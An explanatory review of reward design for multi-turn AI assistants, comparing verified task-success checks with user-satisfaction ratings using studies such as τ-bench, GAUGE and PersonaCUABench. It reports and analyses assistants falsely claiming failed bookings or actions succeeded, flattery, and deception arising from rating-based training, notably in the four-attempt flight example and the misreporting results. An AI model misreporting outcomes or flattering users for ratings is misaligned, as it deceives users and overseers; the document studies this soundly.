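# Verified task success versus user satisfaction ratings as rewards for multi-turn AI assistants

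## What are the two kinds of reward, and how does each enter training?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT is a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developer has trained it further to answer requests, hold a conversation over many exchanges and, in a growing number of products, operate software for the user. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, the developer gives the attempt a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward attempts more likely.

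A multi-turn assistant's reward can come from the result of the task or from the user, who rates the conversation afterwards. A check of the result might test whether a program passes its tests, an answer matches the key, or the airline's database shows the right seat. An assistant that quickly books the right flight will do well on either measure. Cases where only one score is high are harder, because the developer's choice of reward then changes the direction in which training pushes the model.

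### The training loop

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT. It starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it to imitate a broad set of ideal responses. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely.

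Higher than what, though? A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced it for training on mathematics problems, sampled 64 answers to each question. If the answers in a group have rewards R₁, R₂ and so on, the "advantage" of answer i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

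The update raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it for every token in an answer with a negative one. To keep the model from changing too much, training caps the size of each step and penalizes drifting too far from a reference copy of the model. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the advantage is purely relative, so a rating of 4 out of 5 strengthens the behaviour behind it when the other ratings are 2s and 3s but weakens it when they are 5s.

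Unlike a mathematics answer, which is a single piece of text, an assistant's attempt is a whole conversation, which training treats as one unit called an episode. Training requires thousands of these conversations, so another language model, called a simulated user, normally plays the user. *MUA-RL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained customer-service agents this way on 165 retail and airline tasks. For each task, the agent went through eight episodes of up to 30 turns, with GPT-4o as the customer. Each episode earned a reward of 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it did not. The eight conversations diverged because the agent's and customer's wording varied randomly. Each transcript also included the customer's messages and the output of software tools, but Zhao and colleagues excluded these from the update so that training changed only the probability of what the agent itself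 had written.

The formula subtracts the group's mean reward from each episode's reward, so the result is zero for every episode when all the rewards are the same, and the model learns nothing from that group. With a reward of 1 or 0, this happens whenever a task is so easy or so hard that all eight attempts succeed or all fail. Scores on a five-point scale are less likely to be identical, so ratings can keep changing the model on tasks where a pass-or-fail reward no longer does, though those changes may not improve it.

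### Rewarding a reply, or a whole conversation

For years, the standard method rewarded single replies. Annotators read a conversation up to some point and compared candidates for the assistant's next message, and the developer trained the model towards the ones the annotators preferred. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, formally describe this as a one-step decision problem, in which the model acts once and receives feedback immediately. Their alternative collects feedback on complete conversations, because the value of a message can depend on what comes after it. For example, an assistant that lacks the information to answer well should ask for it, but a rater who sees only the question can hardly tell whether asking was worthwhile without also seeing the user's reply and the answer that follows.

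Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that language models often guess because raters who judge one turn at a time may prefer a complete answer that presumes too much to a question that delays the answer. They propose letting the conversation run for one more exchange before anyone assigns a preference. Suppose two people ask about "football", one meaning soccer and the other the American game. A direct answer can satisfy only one of them, so it scores 1/2. Asking which game they mean, then answering each correctly, scores 2/2. Ties go to the direct answer, so the model isn't rewarded for asking unnecessary questions. In experiments with three open models, training on labels assigned after the extra exchange gave answers 4 to 5% better on F1, a standard accuracy measure, than training on labels assigned immediately.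 The users were simulated and the questions were short factual ones with known answers, which is close to the best case for the method.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to longer tasks such as document editing. It scores a reply by having a simulated user continue the conversation for several turns, then averaging the scores of the resulting conversations. On document editing, this reward beat three rewards based only on the immediate reply. The final text came closer to the goal, in fewer tokens and with more interaction. The gain in interaction is less impressive than the others because the training reward included a language model's score for interactivity. The better evidence comes from a study in which 201 crowd workers wrote documents with different assistants. Those who used the CollabLLM model were 17.6% more satisfied and finished in 10.4% less time.

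A reward for the whole episode can reinforce a question on turn two that prevents a mistake on turn nine, but only crudely. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) points out that under GRPO with one score at the end, every turn in an episode gets the same advantage. A useful question, a pointless apology and a decisive tool call are therefore reinforced or discouraged together, and the difference between them shows only over many episodes. Adding small rewards for individual steps causes other problems. In the same paper, each step in which the agent merely looked something up earned 0.3 points, but the much larger signal from the final outcome outweighed these rewards, and training ended up discouraging look-ups that the task required.

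### The two rewards in symbols

A conversation has a goal g and ends at turn T with the world in state s_T, which may be the contents of a database, the files in a code repository, or the answer handed in. An outcome reward is a function r(s_T, g) that measures what the conversation achieved, without using anyone's opinion of it. A success check is the procedure that computes this reward, such as a test suite, an answer key or a comparison of database states.

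A satisfaction reward is a function u(h), where h is the history of the conversation as the user experienced it, including the user's feelings. The reward is either the user's rating or a model's prediction of that rating.

The two functions miss different things. The conversation affects r only by changing the final state, so twenty tedious questions don't lower r if the booking is right. The user's rating, u, reflects the final state only as far as the user finds out about it. Users usually can't see an assistant's calls to a booking system, so a failed call affects the rating only if the assistant mentions it or the user notices.

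An LLM judge, a language model that scores a conversation in place of a person or a programmed check, can supply either kind of reward, depending on what it is asked to judge. Wu and colleagues use one to decide whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. This is an outcome reward because the model compares the answer with a reference. If the same model were asked to estimate how pleased the user was, its score would be a satisfaction reward.

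### One success check, step by step

The best-known success check for conversations comes from *τ-bench*, a set of customer-service tasks for an online shop (115 tasks) and an airline (50 tasks). Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built it at the company Sierra to test agents, and developers have since turned it into a source of rewards.

1. The agent receives a policy document with the company's rules and a set of tools for reading and changing the company's database. The airline database holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations.
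2. A language model playing the customer receives a written instruction that the agent never sees. One such customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only one of the two is possible she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts.
3. The two converse. The agent may call its tools at any point; the customer sees only the agent's messages. The episode ends when the customer sends a stop signal.
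4. A program compares the database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. In Mei Davis's case the only change must be the return of that one bottle, refunded to one particular credit card. If the databases are identical, this part of the score is 1, otherwise 0.
5. The program searches the agent's messages for information the customer needed, here the figures 54.04 and 41.64. If both are there, this part is 1, otherwise 0.
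6. The reward is the product of the two parts, so that the agent must pass both.

The comparison works only if each task has exactly one correct final database, and most of the work went into ensuring this. If an instruction doesn't say how the customer will pay, for instance, two conversations without mistakes can produce different databases. Yao and colleagues wrote an instruction, ran an agent on it, looked for places where the customer could reasonably have given an answer that led to a different database, and rewrote the instruction until they found none. They ran each retail task more than 40 times and inspected every task with a success rate at or near zero.

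The goal g in this design is what the customer wants, within the limits of the policy. In one airline task, the customer asks to change a basic economy flight, which the rules forbid, so the agent should refuse and propose to cancel and rebook. A customer's rating would not have the policy built in. Yao and colleagues note that a reward of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for a good episode, since an agent could issue a refund without asking for the confirmation that the policy requires.

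The fifth step makes τ-bench's reward depend slightly on the conversation as well as on the final state. Zhao and colleagues dropped that step for training because they found it interfered with learning the right tool calls, which left a reward of the form r(s_T, g). In the successor benchmark, *τ²-Bench*, Barres and Dong (2025) added a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools, just as a real caller can restart a phone. In its airline and retail domains, according to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), success still means providing the required information and ending with the right database. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trains agents on the successor's retail tasks with the database comparison as the reward. It chose retail because the customer there has no tools and so cannot finish the job for the agent.

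### Where a satisfaction reward comes from

The most direct source of satisfaction ratings is a survey. Customer-service departments send one after the conversation, asking people to answer a question such as "Were you satisfied with the help you received?" on a scale. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) reports that many teams track the resulting customer satisfaction score, or CSAT. Training on survey answers is an old idea in the field. In the Alexa Prize, an annual university competition in conversational AI, Amazon's speakers asked people at the end of each chat to rate how they felt about speaking with the bot again, from one to five stars, according to *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018). One team, MILABot, used reinforcement learning on those ratings to choose among candidate replies, according to *Conversational AI* (2018).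 The wording of the question matters because a model trained on whether people want to talk to it again has not been trained on whether it helped them.

Most users never fill in a survey, so companies rely on user signals, which are reactions that a product logs during ordinary use. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, list several that Meta could collect from its chatbot: thumbs up or down, the mood of the next message, whether the user continues the conversation, and whether they come back the next day. They chose the heart emoji, which users put on roughly one message in a thousand. Hearts can't be used to score eight new attempts at the same request, because they are far too rare and no user has seen those attempts.

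Most responses receive no user rating, so developers can train a model to predict one. Han and colleagues took a million logged responses, some of which users had marked with a heart, and trained a language model to estimate how likely a response was to receive one, given up to ten turns of preceding conversation. This estimate, which they call P[Love], can be computed for any response, and they used it as a reward alongside others for helpfulness and safety. OpenAI likewise added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to an update of its GPT-4o model in April 2025. These signals usually apply to a single message, so a developer who wants to score a whole episode has to combine them or else reward individual replies.

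The remaining option replaces real users with a language model that judges from the user's side. In *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (2025), an LLM judge is prompted to estimate the user's satisfaction from 1 to 5 from the transcript alone, considering among other things whether the user seems likely to have reached their goal. *RLHS* (2025) asks a simulated customer instead. In *RLVER* (2025), Wang, Ma and colleagues give the simulated user a persona, a background, a goal and a hidden intention. The simulated user revises an emotion score between 0 and 100 after each reply, and the final score divided by 100 is the reward for the dialogue. The paper calls this reward "verifiable" because each change in the score follows from explicit reasoning steps. But those steps concern how the simulated user feels, and nothing outside the dialogue enters the calculation, so it is still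 a satisfaction reward.

A single satisfaction rating can also mix several judgements, such as how the agent behaved and what result the user got, without fixing how much each counts. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) has a model predict separate scores for conduct and result. Its instructions give a high conduct score to a kind agent who could not repair a defective product, and a high result score to a curt agent who solved the problem.

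### Four attempts at one flight

Suppose a user asks for a flight and the model produces four episodes. In A, it books the correct flight promptly. In B, the booking fails and the assistant claims it succeeded. In C, the booking fails and the assistant admits it. In D, it books the correct flight only after a long series of questions. The user rates each conversation as it ends. The figures in this example are invented, but B and C closely resemble a situation in a real experiment. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a booking tool that fails out of the user's sight, where admitting the failure tends to bring negative feedback.

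| Episode | Success | Success minus mean (0.5) | Rating | Rating minus mean (3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: books correctly | 1 | +0.5 | 4 | +0.5 |
| B: falsely claims to have booked | 0 | −0.5 | 5 | +1.5 |
| C: admits that the booking failed | 0 | −0.5 | 2 | −1.5 |
| D: books correctly after many questions | 1 | +0.5 | 3 | −0.5 |

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns the success column into plus and minus 1 and the ratings column into roughly +0.45, +1.34, −1.34 and −0.45, without changing the order.

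When the ratings are the reward, training reinforces the false claim most, three times as strongly as the correct and efficient booking, and discourages the honest report most. It also discourages D, which did what the user wanted. Using the success check as the reward is clearly better, because it makes both correct bookings more likely and both failures less likely. But it gives the false claim and the honest report (B and C) the same score. The full τ-bench reward, which also searches for required information, would not separate them either. It multiplies the two parts, so a wrong database makes the product zero whatever the assistant tells the customer.

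If the booking system is down, every attempt ends like B or C. All the success scores are 0, so the advantages are also 0, and the model learns nothing from them about whether to lie. The ratings still differ, and they are higher for the attempts that lie.

Much of this depends on when the user gives the rating. If the user gives B a 1 after arriving at the airport and finding no reservation, the mean falls to 2.5 and the differences from it become +1.5 for A, −1.5 for B, −0.5 for C and +0.5 for D. The late rating rewards both correct bookings and, unlike the success check, penalises the lie more than the admission.

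## How closely do satisfaction ratings track task success?

We invented the ratings in the flight example to disagree with the success check. Early researchers on dialogue systems expected ratings and success to agree. They reasoned that a caller who gets the right train should be happier than one who doesn't, so a satisfaction survey should reflect success along with everything else callers care about. This held up reasonably well for at least one telephone system of the 1990s. The evidence for today's agents is much less encouraging, and the difference seems to depend on how much of the result the rater can see.

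### Satisfaction as success minus costs

In 1997, Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, turned the expectation into a formula. They assumed that the overall goal of a dialogue system is to satisfy its users, and that satisfaction depends on whether the task succeeds and on what the dialogue costs the user in time and trouble:

Performance = α · N(κ) − Σ wᵢ · N(cᵢ)

κ is task success, and each cᵢ is a quantity to minimize, such as the number of turns or the number of utterances used to correct misunderstandings. These have different units, so N puts them on a common scale by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The weights α and wᵢ set how much each one counts.

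To measure success, a researcher lists the facts that the caller and the system have to exchange, such as the departure city and the time of the train, and compares the values at the end of each dialogue with a key. If P(A) is the share of values that match and P(E) is the share that would match by chance, then

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)).

In one of the paper's illustrations, 79.5% of the values match where chance would give 7.9%, so κ is 0.777.

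Users try the system and fill in a satisfaction survey. A linear regression then finds the weights that best predict their answers from success and costs, so α estimates how much satisfaction rises with success when the costs stay the same.

Walker and colleagues illustrated PARADISE with made-up data on two train-timetable agents. Agent A gets the facts right more often (a mean κ of 0.83, against 0.66 for Agent B), but its dialogues contain far more corrections (27 utterances, against 10.1). The regression gives corrections about twice the weight of success, and Agent B gets the higher overall score. Invented data aren't evidence of how users behave, but the example shows that a high PARADISE score doesn't guarantee success, because an agent can make up for some failures by needing fewer corrections.

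Two years later, Litman and Pan applied the method to real calls in *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System*. Twenty people who had never used a spoken dialogue system each attempted four tasks by phoning TOOT, which looked up train times. Each task had a single correct train, so the times that callers wrote down showed whether they had succeeded. After every call they answered eight questions, which gave a satisfaction score between 8 and 40. Half of the callers could change TOOT's conversational style. They succeeded in 80% of their calls and gave a mean score of 31.60, while the others succeeded in 55% and gave a mean of 26.68.

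Across all 80 calls, satisfaction rose with speech recognition accuracy (weight 0.45) and task success (0.33), and fell slightly with call length (−0.14). Together the three explained 55% of the variation in satisfaction. Litman and Pan report that success and dialogue quality were also the most important predictors in their group's earlier studies.

These callers rated their own tasks, the tasks had known answers, and there is a clear positive link between ratings and success. The survey wording contributed to this link, because questions about whether TOOT had understood the caller and whether the schedule had been easy to find are close to direct questions about success. Callers could also hear many of TOOT's mistakes without needing to check a database. In one call, TOOT asked whether to look up trains to Washington, DC, on Tuesday, when the caller wanted Chicago on Saturday.

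According to *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), PARADISE is still a widely used baseline. However, its fitted weights don't transfer well between systems. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes tests in which researchers fitted the model to one system's dialogues and applied it to another's. The predictions were much better for TOOT than for ANNIE, and the model could not distinguish between groups of users. A positive link between task success and satisfaction among people phoning for train times therefore may not hold for an agent that changes bookings.

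### Satisfied, but failed

An agent that edits a database can fail at its task even when nothing in the conversation looks wrong. One way to measure how often this deceives people is the satisfied-but-failed rate, which is the share of conversations rated satisfactory in which the task failed. If u is the rating, c is the lowest rating that counts as satisfied, and r is the success score (1 for success, 0 for failure), the rate is P(r = 0 | u ≥ c).

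The failure rate among conversations rated satisfactory has to be compared with the base failure rate, P(r = 0). If 57% of all conversations fail, then a 57% failure rate among the satisfactory ones means the ratings are useless for spotting failure. If 90% of all conversations fail, the same 57% would be a considerable improvement on guessing.

Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, compared satisfaction ratings with task success at Amazon, using simulated customers and the retail and airline tasks of τ²-bench. Three annotators read 150 of the resulting conversations and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7, without knowing which agent they were reading or whether it had succeeded. A combined rating of 5 or more counted as satisfied. The second row below is calculated from the published totals.

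| Panel's rating | Task failed | Task succeeded | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied (5 or more) | 23 | 17 | 57.5% |
| Lower | 63 | 47 | 57.3% |
| All 150 conversations | 86 | 64 | 57.3% |

In the table, the panel was satisfied with 27% of the failures and 27% of the successes, so the tasks it was satisfied with were no more likely to have succeeded than the rest.

The full seven-point scale does no better. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, is 0.44, where chance would give 0.5. The correlation between rating and success is −0.147. With 150 conversations, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about −0.30 to +0.01, which nearly rules out any appreciable positive correlation. Careless rating can't explain this, because the annotators agreed closely (Krippendorff's α was 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement).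 They also rated respect, clarity, helpfulness and whether they would return, and none of these ratings tracked success either.

For example, in one conversation a customer called Yusuf Rossi asks how many t-shirt options the shop has, and wants all his pending t-shirt orders changed to a purple, small, v-neck version. The agent checks his identity, lists the options and reports that it has completed both modifications. He is satisfied, and the panel rates the conversation 5.5 out of 7. But the agent gets only 12 of 13 tool calls right and leaves one of the orders unchanged, so the success check gives it zero.

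### What the panel could and couldn't notice

Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that satisfaction carries essentially no information about success. Their panel's ratings support this for the conversations it read, but the rating setup matters a good deal. The annotators were onlookers who had not ordered anything themselves. The written instructions also told them to rate the feeling of being served, and warned that an agent "can feel great yet not actually solve your problem". An annotator who follows these instructions will disregard some of the evidence in the transcript about whether the task succeeded. A shop's own customers have more at stake and receive no such instructions.

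The panel's ratings also reflect task success more than the overall correlation suggests. The paper reports them separately for 12 versions of one agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers deliberately restricted four of these versions, which completed between 0 and 20% of their tasks. Three of the four could write only 48 to 96 tokens at a time, which cut off their messages and tool calls partway through. The panel gave these three the lowest mean ratings of the twelve, from 2.69 to 3.12. The fourth had a limit on its number of steps but no special limit on message length. Each of its replies reads as helpful, but the conversation stops before the agent has done anything. It completed no tasks, yet its mean rating of 4.64 was the second highest of the twelve.

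So the annotators marked an agent down when the damage was visible in the conversation. The overall correlation between ratings and success is still slightly negative, which means they must often have rated failures higher than successes in the other conversations. One possible reason is that an agent sometimes succeeds on these tasks by refusing a customer's request, as the airline's policy requires.

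Bodhwani and colleagues found that an LLM judge with more evidence tracked task success more closely than one with less. They compared the two judges on about 3,700 conversations from 25 agent configurations, and 40.2% of the conversations had failed. The first judge imitated an ordinary shopper and saw only the visible messages. Of the conversations it rated satisfactory, 32.7% had failed, modestly below the overall rate, and its AUC was 0.49. The second judge took the role of an operations supervisor and also saw the tool calls and the customer's goal. Of the conversations it approved, 20.0% had failed, and its AUC was 0.73.

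The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the tool calls, because the supervisor also had different instructions. Its prompt asked about policy and whether the agent had resolved the task. The supervisor's advantage also depends on which conversations are judged. In the comparison that included the human panel, 30 of the 63 conversations that the supervisor approved (47.6%) had failed. Approval from an LLM judge that sees the database calls is better evidence of success than a customer's satisfaction, but it is much less reliable than a success check.

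The satisfied-but-failed rate was 24.1% in the retail domain and 62.1% in the airline domain (325 of 523 conversations). Both figures come from the paper's simulated shopper, not the human panel. Airline tasks may fail more often than retail tasks, so without each domain's base failure rate, we can't tell how much the ratings contributed to the difference.

The same applies to the study's replication, which used math tutoring conversations with human ratings. People rated 31 of these conversations at least 8 out of 10, but 12 of the 31 (38.7%) had a wrong answer. This doesn't show that the ratings were uninformative, because the conversations with lower ratings may have had wrong answers even more often.

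### Averages and single conversations

Average satisfaction ratings can help compare agents even when a single rating is nearly useless for judging one conversation. Among pairs of agents whose success rates were at least ten percentage points apart, the imitation shopper gave the less successful agent the higher mean rating in 10.4% of cases. For pairs with closer success rates, it did so in 29.9%. Average satisfaction can therefore give a company some evidence of whether its new agent is much worse than the old one.

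Style still strongly affects these averages. Qwen3-32B completed 37% of its tasks and averaged 5.60 out of 7, while Llama-3.3-70B completed 33% and averaged 2.76. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 87% but averaged 5.97, only 0.37 points above Qwen. The customer's temperament also affects ratings. Agents succeeded equally often with anxious customers and with sceptical ones who haggled, but the imitation shopper's ratings for the two groups differed by 1.2 points.

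Reinforcement learning can't fall back on averages over agents. Because GRPO compares one model's attempts at the same task, what matters is whether the better-rated attempts are also the more successful ones. Suppose that training raises or lowers the probability of each attempt slightly, in proportion to how far its rating lies above or below the mean. If η is the size of the step, then

change in success rate = η × Cov(u, r),

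where the covariance is taken over attempts at that task. If it is zero, training on ratings leaves the success rate where it was, on average, while changing whatever else the raters respond to. If it is negative, success declines. GAUGE's panel read conversations about different tasks with different customers, so its correlation is only a rough guide to this quantity.

### Raters who could have checked

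The onlooker problem goes away when people rate answers to their own questions. In *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) recruited 49 programmers, eight of them for a pilot, and had them use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to find out whether a medical-records program meets the requirements of HIPAA, the American health privacy law. These requirements, such as protecting the integrity of patient data, are "non-functional" (the NFR of the title). They concern the whole system, and no single unit test can show whether they are met.

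For each requirement, the programmers rated three parts of the assistant's answer from 1 to 4: how fully the program meets the requirement, why, and which lines of code are relevant. Two experts had already agreed on reference answers. F1 combines the share of the assistant's answers that were right with the share of the right answers that it found. BERTScore measures how similar two texts are in meaning.

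| Part of the answer | Mean rating out of 4 | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| How far the program meets the requirement | 3.27 | F1 of 0.381 |
| Reasoning | 3.31 | BERTScore F1 of 0.520 |
| Location in the code | 3.34 | F1 of 0.203 |

The programmers liked the locations at least as much as anything else, although the locations were mostly wrong. The published F1 score for this row is higher than the average of precision (0.151) and recall (0.142), which is impossible if all three figures cover the same items, but accuracy is poor on any of these numbers. For example, when the requirement was that the system have procedures for creating passwords, the assistant cited a file that resets passwords, and the participant strongly agreed.

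High ratings next to low accuracy show that people overrated the assistant. They don't yet show that the ratings failed to follow accuracy up and down, since programmers could be too generous throughout and still give better answers higher marks. To examine that, Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues fitted a PARADISE model to 32 dialogues. They began with 21 possible predictors of satisfaction and repeatedly removed the least significant. Task success was the last to go, with a p-value of 0.134. Three predictors remained:

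Satisfaction = −0.583 · N(words per response) − 0.485 · N(turns that supply data) + 0.422 · N(proactive turns)

The second of these is nearly the same as conversation length, since its correlation with the number of turns is 0.981. The programmers preferred short answers, short conversations and an assistant that took the initiative. Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues warn against optimizing an agent for this formula because they expect that doing so would make the agent's wrong answers more convincing.

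Thirty-two dialogues are too few to support the summary in their slides that the model showed being right did not predict satisfaction. With 21 candidate variables, a real effect of moderate size could easily fail to reach significance, and with a different sample the model might have kept task success and dropped something else. It is also unclear what the discarded variable measured. Its maximum was 1.80, although κ can't exceed 1, and its mean of 0.95 is hard to reconcile with the low accuracy in the table. TOOT's callers produced 80 dialogues, which showed a clear effect. The programmers' ratings don't establish how strongly task success and satisfaction are linked, and the mean scores are better evidence that something was wrong.

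Unlike Yusuf Rossi, the programmers could have checked the result by opening the cited file. In a similar case from the tutoring conversations, a student has to count the passes when 11 players each pass a ball to every other player three times. The tutor correctly works out that one player makes 30 passes but then gives the total as 165, when 11 times 30 is 330. A person rated this conversation 10 out of 10. Raters who don't do the multiplication can miss the error even with the numbers on the screen, and people often turn to an assistant to avoid that kind of work.

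### Showing the user the result

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCUABench*, come closest to directly testing the effect of what the rater can see. They tested nine models as computer-use agents, which operate websites through a browser, on 74 tasks. Some tasks involved finding information, and others involved taking an action, such as sending an email or booking a stay. Each model attempted every task in its original wording and as phrased by four simulated users with different backgrounds, for a total of 3,330 runs. When the agent finished, the simulated user rated it from 1 to 5 and judged whether it had done the task. For actions, the user then saw what had changed on the site and judged again.

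Simulated users at first judged that the agent had done the task in 56% of 800 failed attempts at actions. After they saw the state of the site, that share fell by about half, to 27%. The conversation and the rater stayed the same, so the new evidence is the obvious explanation for the drop.

Some of the remaining 27% may be correct. In one task, a user wants to hire somebody on a freelancing site and asks the agent to confirm a fixed price before sending any offer. The agent prepares the offer and stops, and the user gives it 5 out of 5. The success check requires a sent offer, so it records a failure. Li and colleagues counted 1,230 runs in which a simulated user's request scored lower than the original wording of the same task. In 11.2% of these, the agent had stopped because the user asked it to. Such cases would raise the satisfied-but-failed rate because of errors in the check rather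 than in the users' ratings.

Misreporting accounts for another part of the gap. Excluding the requested stops, Li and colleagues had 205 action runs that lost points. Mean satisfaction was 3.47 and users judged 55% of the tasks done when the agent's last message misdescribed the outcome, compared with 3.13 and 41% when the message was accurate. The difference is moderate, and runs with false reports may have differed in other ways, but its direction is what one would expect if users were relying on the agent's account.

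Successful runs also often get low ratings. When the user had a persona, the agent completed everything the original task required in 646 runs, but only 62.7% of these got the top rating and 25.9% got 3 or less. With the original wording, 84.1% of complete successes got the top rating. The simulated users add wishes of their own that the success check doesn't cover. Some of the low ratings presumably reflect these wishes, so in these runs a rating can contain information that the check lacks.

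Average satisfaction again tracks task success more closely than ratings of single runs do. Task completion fell from 0.689 with the original wording to 0.402 with older users, and mean satisfaction fell from 4.04 to 3.10. Across kinds of task, however, higher completion did not always come with higher satisfaction. With the original wording, agents completed 0.48 of the productivity tasks, which all ask for actions, and satisfaction was 4.49. On community tasks, where the user asks for information and can read the whole result, completion was 0.84 but satisfaction was only 3.36. These tasks differ in many ways, but the ratings are consistent with users taking actions on trust and judging answers by reading them.

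One language model, GPT-5.6-terra, played all 44 personas and gave all the ratings. It had access to the original instruction throughout, so its goal may have been more exactly defined than most people's goals are. Li and colleagues say that simulated ratings cannot replace feedback from real users. A person might be less likely than a language model to accept an agent's report, or might not look at the site even when invited to. The drop from 56% to 27% is therefore good evidence that the mechanism exists, but only weak evidence of how large the effect would be in people.

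### What only the user knows

Users can miss evidence that the log contains, but they also have evidence of their own. For *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) asked college students to submit their ChatGPT conversations for two weeks, with a rating and a note on what they had wanted and how it had gone. The 194 usable reports had a mean rating of 4.19 out of 5, yet the researchers classed 23.1% of the conversations as failures. They counted a conversation as a failure only when the student's note or rating indicated that the goal had not been met, and they read the transcript to find out why.

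One student sent 16 follow-up messages, gave a rating of 4, and wrote that the answers were helpful but inaccurate about 10% of the time. The student knew the subject well enough to catch wrong facts and citations, but nothing in the transcript pointed to a failure, and an outside reader would have seen a long and productive exchange. Another student asked for 25 reputable sources and could use only four. Outside raters like those in GAUGE would have missed both problems, which is a reason to expect actual users to judge task success somewhat better than that panel when they know the subject.

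The failed conversations in this study had a mean rating of 3.02 and the others 4.54. Part of this gap is there by construction, because the researchers had used the ratings to decide which conversations were failures. Ratings also varied by kind of failure. The mean was 2.80 when the model misunderstood the request and 2.60 when repeated attempts made no progress, but 3.57 when the model made factual errors. Ojewale and colleagues think that students had often noticed these errors only in part. Errors that a student missed completely don't appear among the failures, so the true rate is probably higher than 23.1%.

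Students also reported failure in 30.0% of conversations with follow-up messages, against 12.0% of those with a single exchange. Similarly, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding*, found that satisfaction in public logs of coding conversations declines as the conversation gets longer and the user turns to correcting errors. Satisfaction ratings pick up this sort of failure well, because a user who has to ask for the same correction four times will almost certainly notice. It was also the sort of failure that TOOT's callers met most often.

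In all these results, what the rater can observe limits how much the rating can reflect task success. Let o be everything the rater observes about the result, including the assistant's messages, a confirmation page, or a program that runs or crashes. If the result r affects the rating u only through o, then u can't contain more information about r than o does, however honest and careful the rater is. This is the data-processing inequality. A caller who hears the wrong city observes a good deal about the result, while a customer waiting on a database change may have only the agent's word. The programmers who didn't open the file fell well short of this upper limit. Because the assistant writes most of o, its false claim in the flight example could earn the highest rating.

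## Which behaviours does a satisfaction reward teach?

Training on ratings makes an assistant more likely to do whatever tends to come with a high rating. Much of this is good service, such as giving a short answer to someone in a hurry. But users learn about the result mostly from what the assistant tells them, so it can earn the same rating by making a failure look like a success. Companies that trained on real users' reactions mostly report changes in tone, along with some flattery, while the clearest cases of lying come from simulations.

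### The case for rewarding satisfaction

A success check covers only what its designer thought to specify. A rating can also reflect tone, brevity, how much work the user had to do, and preferences that nobody listed, such as the extra wishes that simulated users brought to their tasks in PersonaCUABench. It also lets the user judge the assistant. Han and colleagues make this argument against the usual practice of paying annotators to judge replies by written guidelines, because the annotators' priorities may differ from those of everyday users.

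Ultes (2020), in *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs*, argues for using satisfaction as the reward in telephone systems. To compute task success, a developer must know the caller's goal, which is usually possible only with simulated or recruited callers. Signs that a conversation is going badly look much the same whether the caller wants a hotel or a laptop, so one satisfaction estimate can be used in many domains. Ultes also argues that satisfaction better represents the user's view, and that researchers used task success only because it correlated well with satisfaction.

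For today's agents, a weak correlation between task success and user satisfaction is a reason to stop rewarding success if success matters only as a stand-in for satisfaction. But when a customer needs something done, such as having an order changed, the same weak correlation is a reason to distrust satisfaction ratings.

Ultes tested the idea with 200 calls to a bus information line. Three experts scored each call turn by turn from 1 to 5 for "interaction quality", a less subjective version of user satisfaction, and the median became the label. (So the verdict here came from experts and not from the callers, whose own ratings vary a lot.) A neural network learned to predict the score from clues such as whether the speech recognizer had understood the caller and whether the system was repeating a question. It had no information about the caller's goal. For a dialogue of T turns with a final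 quality score q, the two rewards were

satisfaction reward = 5(q − 1) − T

outcome reward = 20 − T if the task succeeded, and −T if it failed.

A seven-turn dialogue with a quality score of 4 therefore earns 8 points from the satisfaction reward whether or not the caller got the right answer. The outcome reward gives it 13 points if the caller got the right answer and −7 otherwise.

Ultes used each reward to train systems with simulated callers in five new domains, covering hotels and restaurants in two cities and a laptop search. Average success was 98% with either reward when the system understood everything. When the simulator introduced a 30% error rate, success was 82% with the satisfaction reward and 83% with the outcome reward. Dialogues were slightly shorter with the satisfaction reward, and estimated quality was higher at every error rate. The higher quality isn't strong evidence,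 because the same network produced both the reward and the quality estimates. The success rates are more impressive, since the satisfaction reward contained no direct information about success.

However, this setting is about as favourable as one could choose. When a telephone system mishears its caller, the failure is audible, so the network's inputs carried a good deal of information about the result. The system also chose among only 16 to 25 actions, such as asking for a detail or confirming one, so unlike a language model, it could not compose a compliment or invent a confirmation number.

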